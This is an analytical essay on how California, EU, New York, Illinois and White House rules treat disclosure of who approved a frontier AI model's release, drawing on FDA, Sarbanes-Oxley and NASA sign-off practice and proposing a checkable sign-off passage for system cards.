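California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties relevant here apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

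A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. One is reviewing its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Another is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The developer doesn't have to name an officer or a committee, so Google's phrase "the appropriate governance function" would probably be enough.

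Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report. The report must include basic information such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements of the frontier AI framework". A system card that contains all this information counts as the report.

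That last item is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring a sign-off statement. If a framework requires the chief executive to approve a release, the approval is a step taken to fulfil the framework, and a report that omits it is arguably incomplete. A company could reply that a summary can leave out minor steps, but that reply is weak when the missing step is the release decision. No court appears to have considered the question.

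The argument also depends on which document is the company's "frontier AI framework". Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for their legal duties. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework. An approval that only Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires may therefore fall outside SB 53. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for deployment decisions, so it's harder to argue that the Preparedness Framework's rules on the CEO and the advisory group have no legal force.

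### When a sign-off statement is false

SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about how it implements or complies with its framework. It also prohibits any frontier developer from making one about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

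Suppose a company's framework requires a safety committee to review every release, and the chief executive launches a model before the committee reviews it. The company has broken the law even if its system card never mentions the committee, because SB 53 penalizes failing to comply with the framework. If the company also writes "we followed our framework" in the card, it has probably made a false statement.

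The Act therefore penalises false statements about sign-off but does not reward true ones. A company can reduce its legal risk by adopting a loose framework, which is hard to break, and by writing "we determined" in its system card, which is hard to disprove. OpenAI's framework already allows its CEO to decide without the Safety Advisory Group, so a release without the group's advice might not break any rule. The good-faith defence should reassure a company that made an honest mistake about a date, but a cautious lawyer would probably still leave the date out.

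The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a false sentence repeated in several documents could be one violation or several.

SB 53 is weakest on records. When a developer redacts a published document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted original for five years. This requirement doesn't extend to internal records such as meeting minutes or approval memos. The Act gives no agency a specific power to inspect those records, so the Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers or obtain them in a lawsuit.

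Developers don't need a transparency report for models they use only internally, because the Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone else. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may know more than the public about unreleased models such as Anthropic's "Model 2", although the Act doesn't require developers to say in the summary who let staff use the model.

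### Employees who know better

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employer may not punish them for giving information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger or that the company has violated the Act.

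Under the second ground, a risk analyst who knows that the CEO never received the report described in a system card could go to the Attorney General without showing that the model was dangerous. The protection does not extend to telling journalists. It also may not cover an assistant who manages the CEO's diary, even if the assistant knows as much as the analyst. California's general whistleblower law still applies to staff who are not covered employees.

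Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. Each quarter, they must share the reports with officers and directors, except that anyone accused in a report doesn't receive it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

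From January 2027, the Attorney General will publish anonymized information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed. That would give outsiders a first official indication of whether staff use this reporting route.

### The EU code: a fuller account, in private

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Companies can voluntarily follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show compliance. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer than SB 53 to requiring a record of who decided.

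A company that signs must adopt a framework that includes a description of how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The Code divides this responsibility into four parts and gives a model arrangement for each. A company that follows the whole arrangement, as appropriate to its models' risks, is presumed to comply:

| Responsibility | Model arrangement |
|---|---|
| Oversight of risk management | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
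| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | An executive with no responsibility for those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance that the process is adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, supported by internal audit and, where appropriate, outsiders |

None of the four is explicitly the power to release a model, though ownership comes closest. The separation in the third row would be a useful test of existing arrangements. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for example, would fit that role only if the officer were an executive who didn't also run research or products. Future of Life Institute (2025) presents the Code's measures on decisions and responsibility alongside the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is a convenient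 starting point for comparing them.

Before placing a model on the EU market, the company must also write a Model Report. A section called "Reasons for proceeding" has three parts:

1. A detailed justification of why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins.
2. The reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.
3. A description of how the company made the decision to proceed, including whether outside evaluators or other external actors influenced it, and how any evaluators' input did so.

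The third part is the strongest requirement of its kind in any of these rules. The Code requires a company to describe how it decided, and a company could try to do this without saying who decided. But it would be hard to write a useful description that way, and a regulator who reads "we determined" can ask for more detail.

The public has no right to that description. Companies give the Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards, but it need not describe the decision process. A signatory can therefore publish a card that gets grade 0 for its release decision, give the AI Office a full account of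 how it decided, and meet the Code's requirements for both documents.

A company acting in good faith may deliver its Model Report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide, without delay, an interim version that includes its reasons for proceeding. So the AI Office should learn how the company decided even when the test results arrive later.

The Code defines a framework or report as "confirmed" when it "has received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures". Companies must confirm the framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and give the AI Office any update to a Model Report within five business days of confirming the update. To prove that it met those deadlines, a company would need a dated approval. But these are approvals of documents, and a company might approve a report and the release on different days.

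### Which records the AI Office can request

Companies that sign the Code must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation so that they can give them to the AI Office on request. This is the clearest duty to record decisions in the legal texts. However, the Code doesn't require companies to keep this information in one file, and they may compile it after the request arrives. Solozobov's standard for governance evidence is stricter because it requires someone to record the evidence at the time of the decision. A company could comply with the Code using scattered emails and calendar entries, from which it might be difficult to establish what information the deciders had. The Code requires companies to keep technical documents, such as descriptions of the model and its evaluations, for ten years, but it doesn't clearly apply that period to the record of decisions.

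Signatories must also assess their own adherence to their framework at least once every 12 months after placing a model on the market, listing any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for them. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in 2024. The Code doesn't require signatories to publish the assessment. It also doesn't expressly require them to send it to the AI Office, which would presumably have to ask for it.

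The Code is weaker than SB 53 on whistleblowing. It lists an absence of retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture, and leaves enforceable protection to the EU's whistleblower directive and national law.

Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can comply with the AI Act by appropriate methods other than following the Code, and that the Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models or order recalls take effect on 2 August 2026. The Code contains no fines, but Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, that is far more than California's $1 million penalty.

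### New York: similar duties, no audit

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed and replaced the original article, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, so summaries written in 2025 may describe rules that no longer exist.

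Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York, like California, will require a transparency report before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also file disclosure statements with a state office and pay towards its costs. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended Act has a section on rulemaking, so the state may be able to add detail about what companies must file.

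New York's Act doesn't require independent audits and has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A state regulator reviewing sign-offs therefore has developers' filings but not the help of auditors or whistleblowers, the two groups most likely to know whether the filings are accurate.

### Illinois: an auditor with access

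Illinois took much of SB 315 from California's law, including the framework, the transparency report, the ban on false statements and the good-faith defence. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit requirement, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

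The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework, and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out.

"Empowerment" bears on whether the officers were free to refuse, which is the hardest part of a sign-off claim to check. A thorough auditor would ask whether a safety officer had ever stopped or delayed a launch and what happened next, but a less careful one could just confirm that the company had appointed someone. It's also unclear whether the phrase covers the people who approve releases or only those who run the compliance programme.

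The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company published. That should include approval records if the framework requires approvals. The company may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises or banning notes. It can pay the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, might have trouble meeting that condition.

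Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Anthropic's policy has no such rule for its voluntary compliance review. Redaction remains a problem because the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive a redacted copy. The company must keep the unredacted report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, so the auditor's findings should survive for later investigators.

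The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list everyone who worked on the audit. Illinois has no equivalent rule for the people who released the model. From 2027, companies will have to file a disclosure statement naming three contacts, one of whom answers official inquiries, but a contact need not have taken part in any decision.

California's SB 53 already requires almost the same anonymous reporting channel as the Illinois Act, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as an advance. California's law is stronger for an employee who suffers retaliation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that SB 53 lets covered employees sue and recover legal fees, whereas Illinois expressly rules out private lawsuits under its Act.

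SB 315's framework duty begins on 1 January 2028, so the first audits probably won't cover the disputed decisions of 2026. The law doesn't set a deadline for completing the first audit, so the first published report could come well after January 2028. An auditor reviews a year of conduct and may check only a sample of releases.

Two Californian bills from 2025 dealt with outside checking of AI, though neither was mainly about recording who approved a model. SB 813, as introduced, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers against safety standards, with some legal protection for those that took part. This could have given an outside body a reason to check adherence. AB 1405 proposed a register of AI auditors, which could have helped the public judge who was doing the checking. In July 2026, California still didn't require an independent audit.

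### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that no law enforces. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The accord could still matter for companies that have promised little about governance. Google's framework doesn't mention its board, so if the company set up a board committee with a defined role, outsiders could check whether its next safety report mentions that committee. An external auditor might also see who approved each model years before Illinois requires it. The benefit to the public depends on whether the companies publish what the committee and the auditor find, which the reported terms leave open.

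Companies could also face legal consequences for what they claim about the accord. OpenAI, for example, has said that its agreements with outside assessors fulfil its commitments. Breaking the accord doesn't itself violate SB 53, but a claim like that could if it were materially false and concerned how a company manages catastrophic risk.

Less is publicly known about a separate federal arrangement, the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems under the president's executive order of 2 June. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) on 9 September objected to a confidential process and urged the president to release the framework. While the framework is secret, readers can't tell whether developers have to tell the government who approved a model.

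### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have penalized a developer under any of these rules. The best-known complaint under SB 53, The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, has not led to a public ruling. The Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026, and New York's law and the Illinois audit duty have not yet taken effect. The absence of fines is therefore weak evidence that companies are complying. It also means that companies' own lawyers largely decide what "other steps taken" means in California and what "how the decision was made" means in the EU.

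| Legal text | Must the developer identify who decided? | To whom | Does the public see it? | Who can demand the underlying record | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, though "other steps taken" arguably covers a required approval | The public, if it applies | Yes, in the transparency report | No specific power; the Attorney General through general powers or a lawsuit | Up to $1 million per violation |
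| EU code of practice | Not by name, but it must describe how it decided and who is responsible for risk | AI Office | Not necessarily | AI Office, on request | None in the Code; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |
| New York RAISE Act | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, but an auditor must assess the role of senior personnel | The auditor | A redacted audit report | The auditor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
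| White House accord | Not established | Not established | Not established | Presumably the external auditor | None |

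## How to write a statement that can be checked

None of the laws now in force requires a developer to tell the public who approved a model, so what readers learn depends largely on whoever drafts the card. A useful sign-off passage needs only about 100 words if it covers seven points:

| Include | What an outsider can do with it | Wording that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework's version and date | Find the rules that applied that day | "In line with our framework" |
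| Each decision taken | Separate the threshold determination from the judgement on safeguards and the release decision | "We judged the model safe" |
| The role that took it, and any body that advised | Compare them with the roles in the framework | "We determined" |
| The dates of the decision and the release | See whether approval came first | "Before launch" |
| The evidence, by title and date | Ask for that document, or notice a later correction | "After extensive testing" |
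| Any dissent or conditions, or a statement that there were none | Learn whether anyone objected, and check later that the company kept the conditions | "After careful discussion" |
| Who was informed, and when | See whether the board could still have acted | "With board oversight" |

The passage should give the framework's date as well as its version number, because companies have changed a framework's text without changing the number. If the decision depended on a disputed reading of a rule, the passage should also state that reading and say who adopted it. OpenAI left that question open in the GPT-5.3-Codex card.

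Verbs should match roles. For example, a committee "recommended", an officer "approved" and a board "received". A drafter who writes "reviewed" should add what the reviewer could have changed.

The drafter should take the facts from the approval record and have the officers confirm the wording. If the card is ready before the officers decide, the company can add the passage on release day and log the edit, as OpenAI does for other changes to the Astra card. A minor update needs only a sentence on who decided that it didn't require full testing, and why.

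### Three fields where people sign

Drug regulators, company executives and spaceflight managers all sign for high-stakes decisions.

| Field | What they sign | Who signs | Who sees it | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approvals | Staff reviews and the letter announcing the decision | Reviewers, team leaders and the responsible director | The public, after approval and with redactions | The publication procedure covers only approved drugs |
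| US company accounts | A certificate for each annual and quarterly report | The chief executive and the finance chief | The public | Officers vouch for the report only as far as they know |
| NASA crewed flights | A certificate of flight readiness | The official who authorizes the flight, and senior managers who concur | Mainly NASA, which has published some | Signatures don't keep out pressure from programme goals |

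The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the best model for recording disagreement. Under its staff manual, *NDAs/BLAs/Efficacy Supplements* (FDA, 2016), a team leader who disagrees with a reviewer writes a second review explaining the difference. An office director who makes the final decision must record why they agree or disagree with the staff. If a division director recommends rejecting a drug and the office director approves it, both reviews count as the official summary of the decision. A similar rule would fill the gap in OpenAI's framework for cases where the chief executive overrules the Safety Advisory Group.

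The U.S. Code (2020) also requires the FDA, before approving a drug with a new active ingredient, to either consult an advisory committee or summarize in its decision letter why it didn't. A developer could adopt the same rule for its own advisory group. If OpenAI's chief executive decided on a model before the SAG had finished, the card could give the reason in one sentence.

The FDA judges other companies' products, so publishing an internal disagreement probably harms it less than it would harm a developer. The manual's procedure for publishing files also starts only when the agency approves a drug. A developer that published only after approval would write nothing about models it held back, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, so it should also write a sign-off passage when it decides against release.

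Company accounts are a closer match, because executives vouch for their own company's document. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify that they have reviewed each report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission and presents the finances fairly. Freedom Holding Corp.'s *Certification of Principal Financial Officer*, a typical example, begins "I, Evgeniy Ler, certify that", which names the person making the claim, as "we determined" does not.

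The law also makes it difficult to sign casually. When the rules came out, Ropes & Gray (2002) noted that officers couldn't have someone else sign under a power of attorney, and that companies had to keep the signed originals for five years. A second certificate, under section 906, carries criminal penalties for an officer who knowingly certifies a report that falls short of the legal standards (Dorsey & Whitney, 2002). FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* advises officers to read and understand the whole filing, and to be able to explain why they believe each statement in it. A chief executive could apply that test to a Capability Report or a Risk Report.

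The phrase "based on the officer's knowledge" is a weakness, because an executive who knows little can sign truthfully. The rules partly deal with this by requiring companies to maintain and regularly evaluate controls on how information reaches their reports, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission*, a summary by Congress's audit office. A system card can partly address the same weakness by identifying the report that the officers read, because an investigator can then check what information they had.

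NASA divides the responsibility among more people. Its *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022) covers commercial flights to the International Space Station. The head of space operations signs a statement that includes "I authorize NASA Crew to fly". The directors of three NASA centres and the agency's chief engineer, chief safety officer and chief medical officer each sign a separate statement about their own area. The company that built the spacecraft also signs one at an earlier stage. NASA still uses signed certificates. A photograph in NASA (2026) shows two officials on 12 March after they signed the certificate for Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon.

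If an office can't meet part of its statement, it files an exception against that part, and the review's chair must resolve or accept the exception before the flight. A board member can agree, disagree but support the decision, or raise a formal dissent. NASA records the dissent against a specific statement, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the agency's Administrator. An older guide, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, defines a dissent as a disagreement that someone thinks is important enough for senior managers to review and asks the agency to record. That definition would suit a system card, because the drafter wouldn't have to report every argument in a meeting.

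In June 2006, NASA's safety director, Bryan O'Connor, and chief engineer, Chris Scolese, objected to launching the space shuttle Discovery because they feared that foam falling from the fuel tank could destroy it. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reports that both men crossed out "I concur with proceeding with this mission" on the certificate and wrote that they were "no go". They added that they wouldn't appeal, and Scolese explained that the crew could shelter on the space station. A reader learns from a few words that they objected, why, and what made the risk tolerable to them. NASA made the review documents public, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*.

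NASA's plan normally keeps such records in internal files. The records include signed certificates, an audio recording, and minutes detailed enough to show the logic of the decision.

NASA's process has not protected it from poor decisions. In June 2024, two astronauts flew to the space station on Boeing's Starliner for a mission of 8 to 14 days. After the spacecraft's thrusters malfunctioned, NASA sent it back without the astronauts. Administrator Jared Isaacman said in February 2026 that NASA had let its goal of having two transport companies "influence engineering and operational decisions" (NASA). He thought this was worst during and just after the mission, and he didn't mention the certificate. But SpaceQ, summarizing the investigation, reports that overlapping roles made it unclear who had authority and that people saw leaders as dismissive of dissent, even though the programme had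 written procedures for both authority and dissent.

### A model passage

Suppose a company's framework requires the chief executive and the head of safety to decide together, after hearing from a safety committee, and to inform the board's risk committee before release. The card for its new model, Heron 3, could read:

> On 4 May 2027, under version 2.1 of our Safety Framework (1 March 2027), the chief executive and the head of safety determined that Heron 3 had reached the cybersecurity threshold but not the biology threshold, found its safeguards sufficient, and approved it for release on 11 May. They had read the safety committee's report of 29 April, which recommended release by six votes to one. The dissenter wanted longer tests of the misuse filters, so the officers limited Heron 3's network tools to vetted customers until those tests finish. The board's risk committee received the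 report and the dissent on 5 May.

This passage would earn grade 4, the top of the scale. At grade 1, the same facts might read:

> We determined that Heron 3 has reached our cybersecurity threshold but not our biology threshold. We believe its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and we are limiting some of its tools at launch.

Both passages are true, and the second is a third as long. Readers can learn from it which threshold the model reached and that the company has imposed a limit. They can't tell that the company set the limit in response to an objection, or when it should end. The company could lift the limit in June without finishing the tests, and nobody outside would know that the company had broken a condition. Readers also can't tell that the board's committee had six days to object before the release.

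The grade 1 passage would also still be true if the company had broken its approval procedure. For example, if the chief executive had approved Heron 3 alone while the head of safety was on leave, only the first passage would be false.

### Objections

Naming people can expose them to harassment, and dissenters have to keep working with the people they opposed. The FDA asks staff who took part in an approval whether it may name them on a public list. In one approval file, the *Officer/Employee List* reads, "No Officers/Employees consented to be identified."

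Giving roles instead of names solves most of this problem, because a reader comparing a card with a framework needs only the title. A title still identifies the chief executive, whose position is already public. The Heron 3 passage protects the dissenter by giving the vote and the reason but not the person's role, though colleagues on a small committee will still know who it was. The company can give the names privately to an auditor, who may want to interview the people involved.

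Lawyers are likely to worry more that records invite lawsuits. Committee members who expect a court to read their words may speak less frankly or keep their doubts out of the minutes. A developer can reduce these risks by publishing only the outcome and a sentence on any dissent, and letting an auditor read the minutes in private. It could also withhold the reason for a dissent for a fixed period, such as six months. A court could still order the company to hand over the minutes, so these measures only partly answer the objection. But a dated record can also help an honest company, for instance if it needs the good-faith defence in California's law.

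The evidence from NASA on candour is mixed. Scolese said in 2006 that "everybody was free to express their views", although he knew his objection was on an official document. The Starliner investigation suggests that a formal right to dissent doesn't make people feel heard. Neither case shows whether publishing dissents makes people less candid.

Some details can help attackers, but roles, dates and version numbers are useless for misusing a model. The evidence and the dissent can be more sensitive. For example, a reader could infer from the Heron 3 passage that the misuse filters might be weak. A cautious drafter could write "longer tests of one safeguard" and name the safeguard once the tests are over. NASA redacted proprietary and private information from the Starliner report before publishing it, and outsiders could still read its findings on leadership.

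A company can also commit to a report without publishing it. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file changes the code. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe using hashes to show that nobody has tampered with the data behind an AI system. If a card included the hash of the report that the officers approved, an auditor could later confirm that the company had handed over the same version, but not that the officers had read it.

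The last objection is that signing becomes routine, and neither roles nor delayed publication helps with that. The certificates for company accounts use nearly the same words every quarter. Zito (2020) wrote in *SOX302 Certifications* that senior managers "universally reviled" them, along with the related reports on internal controls. This is weak support, since managers can dislike a duty and still take it seriously. But a developer that releases a model every month could easily end up copying the last card's sign-off and changing the date.

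Private access for auditors is the best answer here, because they can check how long the officers had the report, what questions they asked, and how often they sent it back or refused. Solozobov suggests something similar for automated decisions, where a change in decision times or in how often people override the system can be a warning sign. If the officers approved 20 models in a row within an hour of receiving each report, an auditor should ask why.

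A drafter who loses most of these arguments to the company's lawyers should still push for one sentence: "On 4 May 2027, the chief executive and the head of safety approved the release of Heron 3 under version 2.1 of our Safety Framework." It discloses no evidence or dissent, but it would get grade 3, and an outsider could check it against the framework and the launch date.
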